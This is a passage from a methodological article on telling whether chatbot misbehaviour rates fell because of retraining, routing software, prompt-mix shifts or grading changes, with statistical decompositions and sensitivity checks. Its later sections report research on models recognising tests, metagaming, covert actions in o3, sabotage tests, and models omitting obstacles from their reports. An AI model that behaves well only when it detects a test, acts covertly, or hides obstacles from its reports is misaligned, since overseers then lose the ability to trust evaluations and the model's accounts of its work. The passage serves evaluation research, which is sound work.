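| Area | Fall in production, against August's GPT-5 | Test answers that met the standard, earlier and updated GPT-5 | Implied fall in test failures | Fall in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
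|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The automated tests give both models the same prompts, so they come closest to measuring a training effect. They leave little doubt that the new weights handle difficult conversations better, but they probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. Such a test contains few prompts on which only the new model fails. The clinicians found smaller reductions, which are hard to compare with the others because the baseline was different, and they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the answers.

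In all three areas, test results improved by about as much as the production rate fell, or more. Retraining could therefore explain the whole fall in production, if it helped as much in ordinary sensitive conversations as on the test prompts. But OpenAI also changed the software around the model between August and October.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before answering, whichever model the user had picked, and promised parental controls within a month. By late September the company was testing the new routing message by message, according to the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 3 October it released the retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model, and changed the router again, so that sensitive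 messages from people using the default setting or a model without reasoning would go to the retrained model (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

The production figure therefore measures the joint effect of M and S, plus any change in the conversations themselves. A user who had chosen GPT-4o would have received GPT-4o's answer to a desperate message in August and GPT-5's in October. The router caused that switch, although it would have helped less without the retrained model. Separate figures for August, for the days in late September when the router was running with the old weights, and for October would have helped to distinguish the effects of M and S, but OpenAI gives a single reduction for each area.

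For psychosis and mania, OpenAI states that the reduction applies to responses in challenging conversations about mental health. If people in distress had made up half as large a share of ChatGPT's users in October, or if students returning to school had sent many more homework questions, that alone would not have changed the rate within these conversations. The wording for self-harm and emotional reliance is less clear. If those two rates are shares of all responses, a drop in the number of people in distress would also lower them.

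Restricting the count to sensitive conversations does not control for how severe they are. It can also hide an improvement, because the model's early replies affect whether a conversation becomes sensitive. In a hypothetical example, a model has 1,000 sensitive conversations. It fails in 5% of the 600 with mildly distressed people and 30% of the 400 with severely distressed people, which makes 150 failures, or 15% overall. A new model calms all the mildly distressed people in its first reply, so their conversations no longer count as sensitive, but it does no better with the severely distressed people. It fails in 120 of the remaining 400 conversations, so the failure rate doubles to 30% even though fewer people received a bad answer.

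OpenAI's figures are good evidence that people in distress got better answers in October than in August. A business that runs the same weights in its own software, without OpenAI's router, should rely on the test results instead.

### Weekly variation under a single model

A before-and-after difference is easier to judge if the developer knows how much the rate varies without a new model. Williams and colleagues computed weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. They also left out GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data. They expressed each change as a factor, so a rise from 10 to 20 and a fall from 20 to 10 both count as 2.

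The median variation was larger within a deployment than between models, but above the 75th percentile, variation between models was larger. A very large change at a release is therefore harder to dismiss as normal fluctuation than a typical one.

Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if spread evenly. At the model's average rate for hateful content, a typical week would contain about five flagged responses. Chance alone would often produce three in one week and seven in another, a ratio as large as the one between the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Chance matters much less for more common problems. In 268 responses per 100,000, or about 70 a week, the model presented as fact something it had reason to think was false, so a doubling of that rate would need another cause.

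Chance also affects the largest changes between models. Extremist content rose by a factor of 18 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the biggest increase among the types of disallowed content, but only from almost no flagged responses to about four. Hateful content rose only 3.3-fold, from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, but this is much stronger evidence of a real change because it corresponds to a rise from roughly 23 flagged responses to roughly 76.

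If the weights stayed the same throughout a deployment, any weekly variation beyond chance came from the users, the surrounding software or the log. OpenAI's release notes list several of the software adjustments that Williams and colleagues warn about. On 10 January 2026, in the middle of the period sampled for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reduced the model's thinking time. It did this on purpose for the Standard and Light settings and by accident for the Extended setting, which it did not correct until February. A model with less time to check its work may well invent more facts, even with the same weights.

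The routing of sensitive conversations may also have affected GPT-5's rates. Williams and colleagues studied only the reasoning versions of each model. In late September 2025 the router began sending some emotional messages to reasoning models, and after 3 October it sent many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead. If these messages were in the sample, the reasoning model's logs gained a group of difficult conversations and then lost many of them within weeks.

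OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, the day before the sampling period for GPT-5.4 began. Conversations that people had started with the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 continued with GPT-5.4, so some conversations in GPT-5.4's sample may contain earlier replies by a different model. On the graph, replacing M changed X immediately, without any change in what users chose to ask.

### How fast users and their requests change

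ChatGPT's weekly users grew from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). So roughly half or more of the August users had not been weekly users in January. The newcomers also differed from earlier users. India came to have more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes further growth across age groups and countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English.

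Following the same people over time does not keep the prompt mix constant either. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Claude users who had signed up a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users, though Anthropic points out that people who disliked the product had probably already left.

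Disempowerment potential rose while the use of Claude was changing in a similar way. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that use had shifted notably over the previous eight months, alongside better models, new features and a broader consumer base. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the personal share of conversations rose from 35% to 42%, while the coursework share fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

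These figures can be used to estimate how much a shift in broad categories matters. If every bad response occurs in a personal conversation, and the rate within personal conversations stays constant, an increase in their share from 35% to 42% raises the overall rate by 20%. If personal conversations are only three times as risky as others, the overall rate rises by about 8%. Such a shift could easily cancel out a modest training effect, but it can't explain why a rate doubles or halves.

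Narrower kinds of request change much faster. Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. By 16 April they had dropped sharply. Requests for hateful or extremist text are also a small part of the traffic, and an election or a violent news story might multiply them in the same way. A developer who wants to rule out a change in the prompt mix therefore has to look at the rare kinds of prompt that produce most of the misbehaviour, because stable proportions of work, study and personal use are only weak evidence that these rare kinds have stayed the same.

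### Interrupted time series

A developer can get more from its logs by using the trend as well as the average. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a line to the rates before a release, extends it past the release, and takes the gap between this line and the actual rates as the effect. The usual equation is

Rₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − t₀)·Dₜ + eₜ

where Rₜ is the misbehaviour rate in week t, t₀ is the week of the release, and Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the weekly trend before the release, c is the jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The last term, eₜ, is the variation that the lines don't fit.

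Suppose a rate falls by 1 per 100,000 every week for sixteen weeks, from 40 to 25, and a new model arrives halfway through. The average is 36.5 before the release and 28.5 after it, so someone comparing only the averages would credit the new model with a fall of 8. The rate was already falling and kept falling at the same speed, so the equation gives c = 0 and d = 0.

A jump is close to the direct effect of whatever the developer changed that day, because users have little time to react in the first day or two. A change in trend could also come from users leaving, slow adoption of the new model, or an unrelated drift in what people ask. The increase in Claude's logs built up over months, so an analysis would probably produce a large d that any of these causes could explain.

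The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the release. This is hard to defend when a release coincides with the start of the school year or an election. Use also varies within the week. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical advice. Comparing the three days before a Friday release with the three days beginning on that Friday therefore compares three weekdays with a period that includes the weekend. Comparing whole weeks avoids this problem but gives users more time to react to the release.

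It also assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant and altered its router on the same day in October 2025, so a jump on that day would combine the effects of both changes, and more weeks of data would not separate them. A change in logging or grading on the release date would cause the same problem. If a developer moves users to the new model over several weeks, there is no single release date, and the analyst has to set Dₜ to the share of traffic that the new model handles instead of 0 or 1.

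Comparing short windows before and after a release requires large samples. A developer needs about 120,000 graded responses from each side of the release to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the misbehaviour rate from 40 to 20 per 100,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 40 to 32 requires almost 900,000 from each side. ChatGPT produces that many responses very quickly, but grading them costs money. These calculations also assume that responses are independent. In practice, a news story can raise the rate for several weeks in a row, and an analyst who ignores this correlation between neighbouring weeks will be too confident in her result.

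She can check for this by running the same analysis on dates when the developer released nothing. If jumps of similar size appear on many of these dates, the jump at the release is not good evidence. The weekly variation that Williams and colleagues found suggests many categories of misbehaviour would fail this check.

A control series, which is a rate that outside events would affect but the release should not, can also help. OpenAI's October update greatly improved the mental health score on its fixed tests but left the extremism score almost unchanged, at 93.3% acceptable answers before and 92.5% after. If both misbehaviour rates had fallen by half in the logs in the same week, a change in logging or in the user base would be a more likely cause than retraining. If only the mental health rate had fallen, the evidence that the update caused the fall would be stronger, though not conclusive,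 because the numbers of people in distress and people asking about extremism may change for different reasons.

A rollback provides a second test of the same change. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. If flags return to their old level after such a rollback, outside events become a less likely explanation, since they would have had to begin with the release and end with the rollback by coincidence. If the developer also reverses software changes that came with the new weights, the drop still doesn't show whether the weights or the software caused the increase.

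## Splitting an observed change by reweighting the logs

An interrupted time series uses one number per week, the overall rate. From the logged conversations behind that number, a developer can also estimate how much of a change came from the prompt mix and how much from the model's answers to each kind of prompt. The basic technique is standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between countries. They apply each country's death rate at every age to the same population, so that a country doesn't look unhealthy just because it has many old people.

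### Two causes

In the hypothetical deployment with high-risk and other prompts, the rate fell from 109.8 to 49.9 per 100,000 when a new model arrived and the share of high-risk prompts halved. Only two of the four combinations of weights and prompt mix occurred. The analyst calculates the other two by applying one month's failure rates to the other month's prompts.

| | Old mix (2% high-risk) | New mix (1% high-risk) |
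|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| New weights | 89.8 | 49.9 |

The total fall is 59.9, which by coincidence is also the top-right entry. If the analyst changes the weights first, the weights account for 20.0 of the fall and the mix for the remaining 39.9. If she changes the mix first, it accounts for 49.9 and the weights for 10.0. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because either change alone would have prevented 10.0 of the failures, which each calculation attributes to whichever change comes first.

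In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed sharing this overlap equally. With pᵢ and rᵢ for the old share and failure rate of prompt kind i, and a prime for the new values, her two parts are

training part = Σᵢ (r′ᵢ − rᵢ) · (pᵢ + p′ᵢ)/2

mix part = Σᵢ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) · (rᵢ + r′ᵢ)/2

They come to falls of 15.0 and 44.9. The 15.0 is the effect the new weights would have if 1.5% of prompts were high-risk, which was true in neither month. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but one of the other figures is more useful for most practical questions. A developer who wants to know how many failures the new model would have prevented in the first month needs 20.0, and one considering a return to the old weights now needs 10.0.

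The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression version in 1973, to study pay gaps. It suits prompts with many recorded features, such as length, language and the number of earlier refusals, which would make far too many kinds for a table. The analyst fits an equation r = a + b·x to each month, where x stands for the features, and splits the change in the overall rate R using their averages x̄:

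R′ − R = b · (x̄′ − x̄) + [(a′ − a) + (b′ − b) · x̄′]

The first term is the mix effect at the old model's failure rates, and the bracket is the training effect on the new mix. In the example, the mix effect is a fall of 49.9 and the training effect is a fall of 10.0. But a straight line fits badly if a model fails mainly on rare combinations of features, such as a request for weapons presented as fiction.

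The parts are also less certain than the total. With 100,000 graded responses from each month, a fall of 59.9 is much too large to be chance. But the training effect of 20.0 depends on about 100 failures among 2,000 high-risk prompts in the first month and 40 among 1,000 in the second, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly −12 to 52. Because that interval includes zero, the developer can be sure that the rate fell but not that the new weights helped.

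### Three or more causes

Suppose a model produces 80 bad responses per 100,000, and then new weights, a new filter and a drop in hostile prompts each halve the rate, leaving 10. An analyst who takes the changes one at a time will credit the first with a fall of 40, the second with 20 and the third with 10, whichever order they are listed in. Averaging each cause's credit over all six possible orders gives its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the Shapley value of each cause is 23.3.

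Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, combine this idea with a causal graph. The graph lets them write the joint distribution of all the variables as a product,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πⱼ P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

Each factor is a mechanism, the rule by which one variable responds to its direct causes, and an analyst can replace one factor with its new version while keeping the old versions of the others. Let v(T) be the change in the misbehaviour rate when she replaces only the mechanisms in the set T. The share of mechanism j is then

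φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

where the sum covers every set T that leaves out j. The shares add up to the total change, and a mechanism that stayed the same gets zero. Two samples always differ a little by chance, so Budhathoki and colleagues first test whether each mechanism changed at all. They check whether a variable still depends on the period after they hold its parents fixed. In the graph of a deployed model, this is a test for an arrow from T, the calendar.

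Their main example compares the incomes of men and women in 30,718 American census records from 1994. In the graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. They attributed almost the whole income gap to the mechanism for occupation, because men and women with the same level of education had different jobs. But the census recorded the level of education and not the subject, and the researchers point out that men more often study science. The coarse education variable therefore shifted some of the difference in education to the mechanism for occupation. A coarse topic label in chat logs likewise makes a change in how people word their requests look like a change in the model.

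Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to explain why a predictive model performs worse in a new place. Their model stays the same while the data change. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same approach to separate a change of scanner from a change in how doctors annotate the images. After a release, the model changes too, so the analyst must treat the response as a variable with its own mechanism, P(Y | M, S, X), which the new weights replace. If the prompt mix and the model are the only two players, the Shapley values are Kitagawa's 44.9 and 15.0.

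Adding the filter as a third factor requires the misbehaviour rate under eight combinations of weights, filter and prompt mix. If the weights and the filter changed on the same day, the logs cover only four of these, the old and new products on each mix. That is enough to separate the prompt mix's share of the change from the product's, but not to divide the product's share between the weights and the filter.

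The method also assumes that mechanisms change independently. If some people left because the new model refused them, the mix part of 44.9 includes their departure, even though it is part of the release's total effect.

### Importance weighting

Prompts rarely fall into two neat classes, so Zhang and colleagues calculate the missing combinations with importance weighting. The analyst takes the old log and gives each prompt x a weight

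w(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

which is how much more common it is in the new month than in the old one. The weighted average of the old labels estimates the old model's rate on the new mix.

A classifier can estimate the ratio of a prompt's frequency in the new month to its frequency in the old month, even when almost every prompt is unique and frequencies can't be counted. The analyst pools equal numbers of prompts from both months and trains the classifier to predict which month each came from. If the classifier gives a prompt probability c of being from the new month, the prompt's weight is c/(1 − c). In the example, a third of the pooled high-risk prompts come from the new month, so their weight is one half. The 100 old failures on high-risk prompts count as 50 and the 9.8 other old failures count as 9.9, which gives the total of 59.9 in the table.

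Reweighting a variable that has parents in the graph requires two classifiers, one that uses only the parents as input and one that also uses the variable. The variable's weight is the second classifier's odds divided by the first's. This separates a change in the variable given its parents from a change in the parents themselves. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of users' activity, which can change because there are more young users or because users of a given age behave differently. With country as the parent of the prompt, a chatbot developer could similarly separate an increase in Indian users from a change in what Indian users ask.

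In principle the same trick works for the model itself. The analyst would keep the old model's logged responses and weight each by the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. They measured the damage with the effective sample size,

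ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which shrinks when a few responses carry most of the weight. It fell below 1% of the log for each of the three altered systems, so nearly 5,000 responses were worth about 20 to 35. Even an identical copy of the logged model reached only 26%, though it should have had 100%, because the probabilities themselves were unreliable.

Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the smoothed estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, slightly worse than chance, because the old model had seldom written anything like the new systems' responses. Scoring new responses generated by each system ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The scores measured general quality, but the difficulty comes from the length and variety of text and would be just as great for misbehaviour. An analyst should therefore reweight the prompts and calculate each model's failure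 rates from its own responses.

### Results where the answer was known

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on several shifts they had created. In one, they took data on intensive care patients from the American Midwest, removed many of the older patients, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. When they added older patients to the training data, the model's performance in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

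They also generated pictures of faces and changed one to six of the mechanisms behind features such as baldness or lipstick. The largest shares matched the mechanisms they had changed about 90% of the time, but 72% of the time when they had changed two. A perfect score was impossible because some of the changes didn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

The method needs a lot of data even for simple problems. In a simulation with only two variables, the typical error in one of the shares was about as large as the share itself with 1,000 samples. With 50,000 samples, the error was about a quarter of the share. Prompts have far more dimensions. No developer appears to have published a Shapley split of a chatbot's misbehaviour rate. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) is the closest application. It reweights a language model's results on one set of prompts to predict its score on another,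 and treats highly variable weights as a reason to collect more data.

### The choice of graph

All of these calculations assume that the graph is correct. Zhang and colleagues, whose two-variable case showed that different mechanisms can cause the same change in error, also ran their method on one dataset with two different graphs. In that dataset, only the way the outcome depended on the predictor had changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the change in error to the predictor's own distribution. When they reversed the arrow, it attributed part of the change to each mechanism.

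This can happen with chat logs. Suppose 20% of conversations are long one month and 10% the next, and that in both months 100 in 100,000 long conversations and 20 in 100,000 short ones contain an invented fact. The overall rate falls from 36 to 28 per 100,000. If long conversations cause the model to invent facts, the whole fall comes from a change in use, but if invented facts cause long conversations, because users write back to complain, the whole fall comes from a change in the model. The second account also requires a change in how often users write back, so the first is simpler, but both fit the logs.

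The ambiguity arises only because the example counts whole conversations rather than single responses. A response can be affected by the text before it but can't affect that text. The analyst may not need to know the rest of the graph. *ShapShift* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a method that requires only dividing the variables into a base set, which could be the prompts, and a set that depends on it, which could be the responses.

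### Overlap in chat logs

Hidden intent is the reason to compare prompts in as much detail as possible, but more detail makes overlap worse. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this trade-off is severe. If every prompt has at least a 10% chance of coming from either month, no classifier can guess the month correctly more than 90% of the time. This limit holds however many features the classifier uses, so each additional feature can on average reveal very little about the month.

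The classifier that produces the weights therefore also tests for overlap. If it identifies the correct month for 95% of prompts it was not trained on, some prompts are at least 19 times as common in one month as in the other, and a single failure in the old log might count as 19 failures. A classifier given the full text could identify the month of many prompts from the name of a new product or a recent news event. Such details may have nothing to do with misbehaviour, but they still produce extreme weights.

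Real prompts change enough over time for this to matter. Seegmiller and Preum found an average similarity of 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, compared with 0.96 between two random samples from the whole collection and 0.61 between groups of users who differed in when they joined and how much they wrote. In a small sample, the later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format. Similarity fell as the time gap grew, so comparing the last weeks before a release with the first weeks after it should give better overlap than comparing whole quarters. The study used only opening messages in English, and full conversations in many languages probably overlap less.

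An analyst can restore overlap by reducing each prompt to a short numerical summary, but the summary may leave out information that matters. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) reweighted GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition maths problems to estimate its performance on altered versions. The estimates were too optimistic, more so when the alteration changed a problem's logic than when it changed only surface details such as the numbers. They built the weights from several different summaries of the text. Most summaries showed almost perfect overlap between the original problems and those with new logic, because they did not capture the difference. Good overlap on a summary is therefore weak evidence that two months of prompts are alike.

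Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the error:

|error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can calculate two of these terms from the logs: σ, which measures how badly the summary predicts failures, and ν, which grows as overlap on the summary gets worse. She has to assume the other three. C_Y and C_D describe how much the missing information would add to predictions of failure and to the weights, and ρ describes how closely these two additions are correlated. To choose plausible values, she can delete a feature she has, such as the number of earlier refusals, and see how large these three terms become.

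Reweighting can do harm if the prompts only appear to have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They estimated its accuracy after two simulated changes that both reduced users' recorded activity.

| What changed | Error if the analyst assumes no change | Error after reweighting |
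|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting almost eliminated the error when the users had really changed, but after the fault it produced more error than not reweighting. Suppose a chatbot's log began to drop the early messages of long conversations. The stored prompts would look shorter and simpler, and an analyst who reweighted them would be correcting for a change in users that never happened.

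### How strong a hidden confounder must be

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden confounder can calculate how strong it would need to be. In the example, the failure rate on high-risk prompts fell from 5% to 4%, so the old rate was 1.25 times the new one. Suppose that the true effect is zero and that a hidden trait of the users produced this ratio. Let a be how many times more common the trait was in the old month, and b how many times more often the model fails when the user has it. The largest false ratio the trait can produce is

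ab / (a + b − 1)

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) shows how large a or b must be once the other is known. In the earlier case of determined and curious users, b is 9, so a must be at least 1.29. The determined users' share of high-risk prompts fell by a quarter, so a is 1.33, just enough to create the whole apparent improvement.

Researchers often report a single figure called the E-value, the strength that is needed if a and b are equal. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula for an observed ratio RR:

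E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 1.25, the E-value is about 1.8. The E-value can be too reassuring for rare misbehaviour, because b is often very large. The 3.3-fold rise in ChatGPT's hateful content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 has an E-value of about 6. But if requests for hateful text are 500 times as likely as other prompts to produce it, a roughly 3.4-fold increase in their share could account for the whole rise. Tax questions to Claude rose by more than that before the filing deadline, so a change of this size in a narrow kind of prompt is quite possible.

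A change in grading can explain away an observed ratio with an even smaller effect. According to *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018), the change only needs to be as large as the ratio. The improvement from 5% to 4% would disappear if the grader had been 1.25 times as likely to flag the same responses in the old month as in the new one.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. If the analyst's method finds an effect anyway, the method or one of its assumptions is wrong. Landesberg and Narayan cite negative controls as a way to use data to contradict an assumption that nobody can test directly.

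The obvious control is the reweighted rate of a misbehaviour that the training should not affect, similar to the control series in an interrupted time series. The same sort of user has to seek out both misbehaviours, or the control will miss a hidden change in hostile users. But the more similar two misbehaviours are, the more likely training against one is to reduce the other. For instance, retraining a model to refuse requests for hateful text may also make it produce less sexual harassment.

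A new model can also behave differently in ways nobody intended, as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking shows. A safer check uses something the model cannot have affected, such as the user's opening message. The analyst leaves one feature of these messages out when calculating the weights, for example whether they contain a slur, and checks whether it is equally common in both months after reweighting. If slurs are still a quarter less common in the new month, the weights have not made the two sets of users comparable. The check works best soon after a release, before the new model has had time to change who uses the product.

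As with a time series, the analyst can also run the procedure on two halves of a single model's deployment, with no release between them. Any estimated training effect well away from zero is then an error or the result of a software change. This check can miss problems that arise only at releases, such as a wave of people who come to test the new model's limits and leave a week later.

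## Test sets and replayed conversations, which hold the prompts fixed

A developer can run the old and new weights on the same stored prompts. If the surrounding software is also the same, a difference in failure rates can't come from a change in who is asking or what they ask. The size of the difference still depends on which prompts the developer stored.

### Fixed test sets

Most safety tests consist of prompts that researchers wrote, or picked from real conversations, because they are hard to answer safely. Running two models on such a test gives a genuine training effect, but only for the test's own mix of prompts. If q₁ is the share of test prompts that are of kind 1, and r₁ and r′₁ are the old and new failure rates on that kind, the difference between the two scores is

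q₁(r′₁ − r₁) + q₂(r′₂ − r₂) + … + qₙ(r′ₙ − rₙ)

The training effect in deployment is the same sum with the traffic shares p in place of the q's, and it can have the opposite sign. Suppose retraining cuts failures on elaborate attempts to trick the model from 5% to 2%, but raises them on all other prompts from 0.01% to 0.03%. A test of only trick prompts would show failures falling by 60%, but if one real prompt in a thousand is a trick, the failure rate in use more than doubles, from about 15 to about 32 per 100,000 prompts.

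OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report its results for hateful content alongside the rates in ChatGPT.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on the test | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hateful content in use (per 100,000) | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The test's failure rate moved in the right direction at every release. Over the whole period, though, GPT-5.4 failed half as often as GPT-5 on the test but more than three times as often in use. Users' requests may have changed, or GPT-5.4 may fail on prompts that were left out of the test because GPT-5 handled them well, but these figures can't show which explanation is right.

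If the test prompts were chosen because the old model failed on them, the developer must also run the old model on them again. Answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that once drew a hateful reply may draw a harmless one from the same weights the next time. Suppose the developer collects prompts on which the old model failed once, and that model fails on each of them 30% of the time. A new model with exactly the same weaknesses will fail on about 30% of the prompts, compared with the 100% recorded for the old model when they were collected.

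### When a model recognises a test

Test prompts are often recognisable as tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. On the causal graph, the features that reveal a test are part of X. Two models that take the same test are given the same features, so the comparison between them is fair. But if retraining makes a model better at recognising tests, or more careful once it has recognised one, its score will improve in a way that does not carry over to ordinary use.

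In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against covert actions. These include secretly withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Covert actions fell from 13.0% of test cases to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. When the researchers edited such remarks into or out of the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists this result among the evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour.

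Some of the fall may therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests. As a rough calculation, suppose a model never acts covertly once it recognises a test, and that training changes only how often it does so. To explain the whole fall from 13.0% to 0.4%, recognition would have to rise from none of the cases to about 97% of them. Models have stated that they recognise a test far less often than that. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that while OpenAI was training o3 for capability, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model stated that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

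A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya track metagaming, their broader term for any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its metagaming. In another test, a high score would have an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as losing abilities. Over the same period, metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of cases and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more awareness does not always go with better behaviour.

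*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on other models, which differ in how large they found the effect to be. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff wrote statements of awareness into the reasoning of several open-weight models and found little change in their answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness raised the refusal rate of one such model, Kimi K2.5. In a third study, researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests are designed, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

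*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. This could in principle stop test recognition from distorting results, but only a developer with access to the model's internals can do it. An outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

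### How often GPT-5.2 could tell

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They compared real use, ordinary tests and replayed conversations, in which the model answers a real user's message again. For the first measure, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, monitors read the model's reasoning.

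| Measure | Real use | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The first measure covers what a model can detect when asked, which is more than it detects unprompted. The result also depends on how the question is worded, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, calibrates its prompts to each judging model. But a gap between 5% and 99% is far too wide for wording to explain. The detectors' reasoning suggests they relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mistook for tests came mainly from people trying out the model or asking for help with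 school assignments.

The 26.8% in the second row pools transcripts from 15 tests for scheming, but nearly all of it comes from one test of whether the model will sabotage safety research. That test supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 transcripts, and 43.7% of its transcripts include a statement by the model that it was being tested. Eight of the other tests produced no such statements. The average awareness rate for a set of tests depends on the mix of tests, just as a misbehaviour rate depends on the mix of prompts.

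The newest models appear to be more aware of being tested than GPT-5.2. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI found still more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If awareness improves behaviour in these tests, two models with equal scores but different awareness may well behave differently in use.

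### Different instructions for the same weights

A fixed test can also isolate an effect of the deployment layer if the developer changes the software but keeps the weights. The two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

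The rise in omissions on the fixed tests is a training effect, and the later reduction is a context effect. Someone who looked only at Codex's logs might see no change, because the new instructions could cancel the increase caused by the new weights.

### Replaying real conversations

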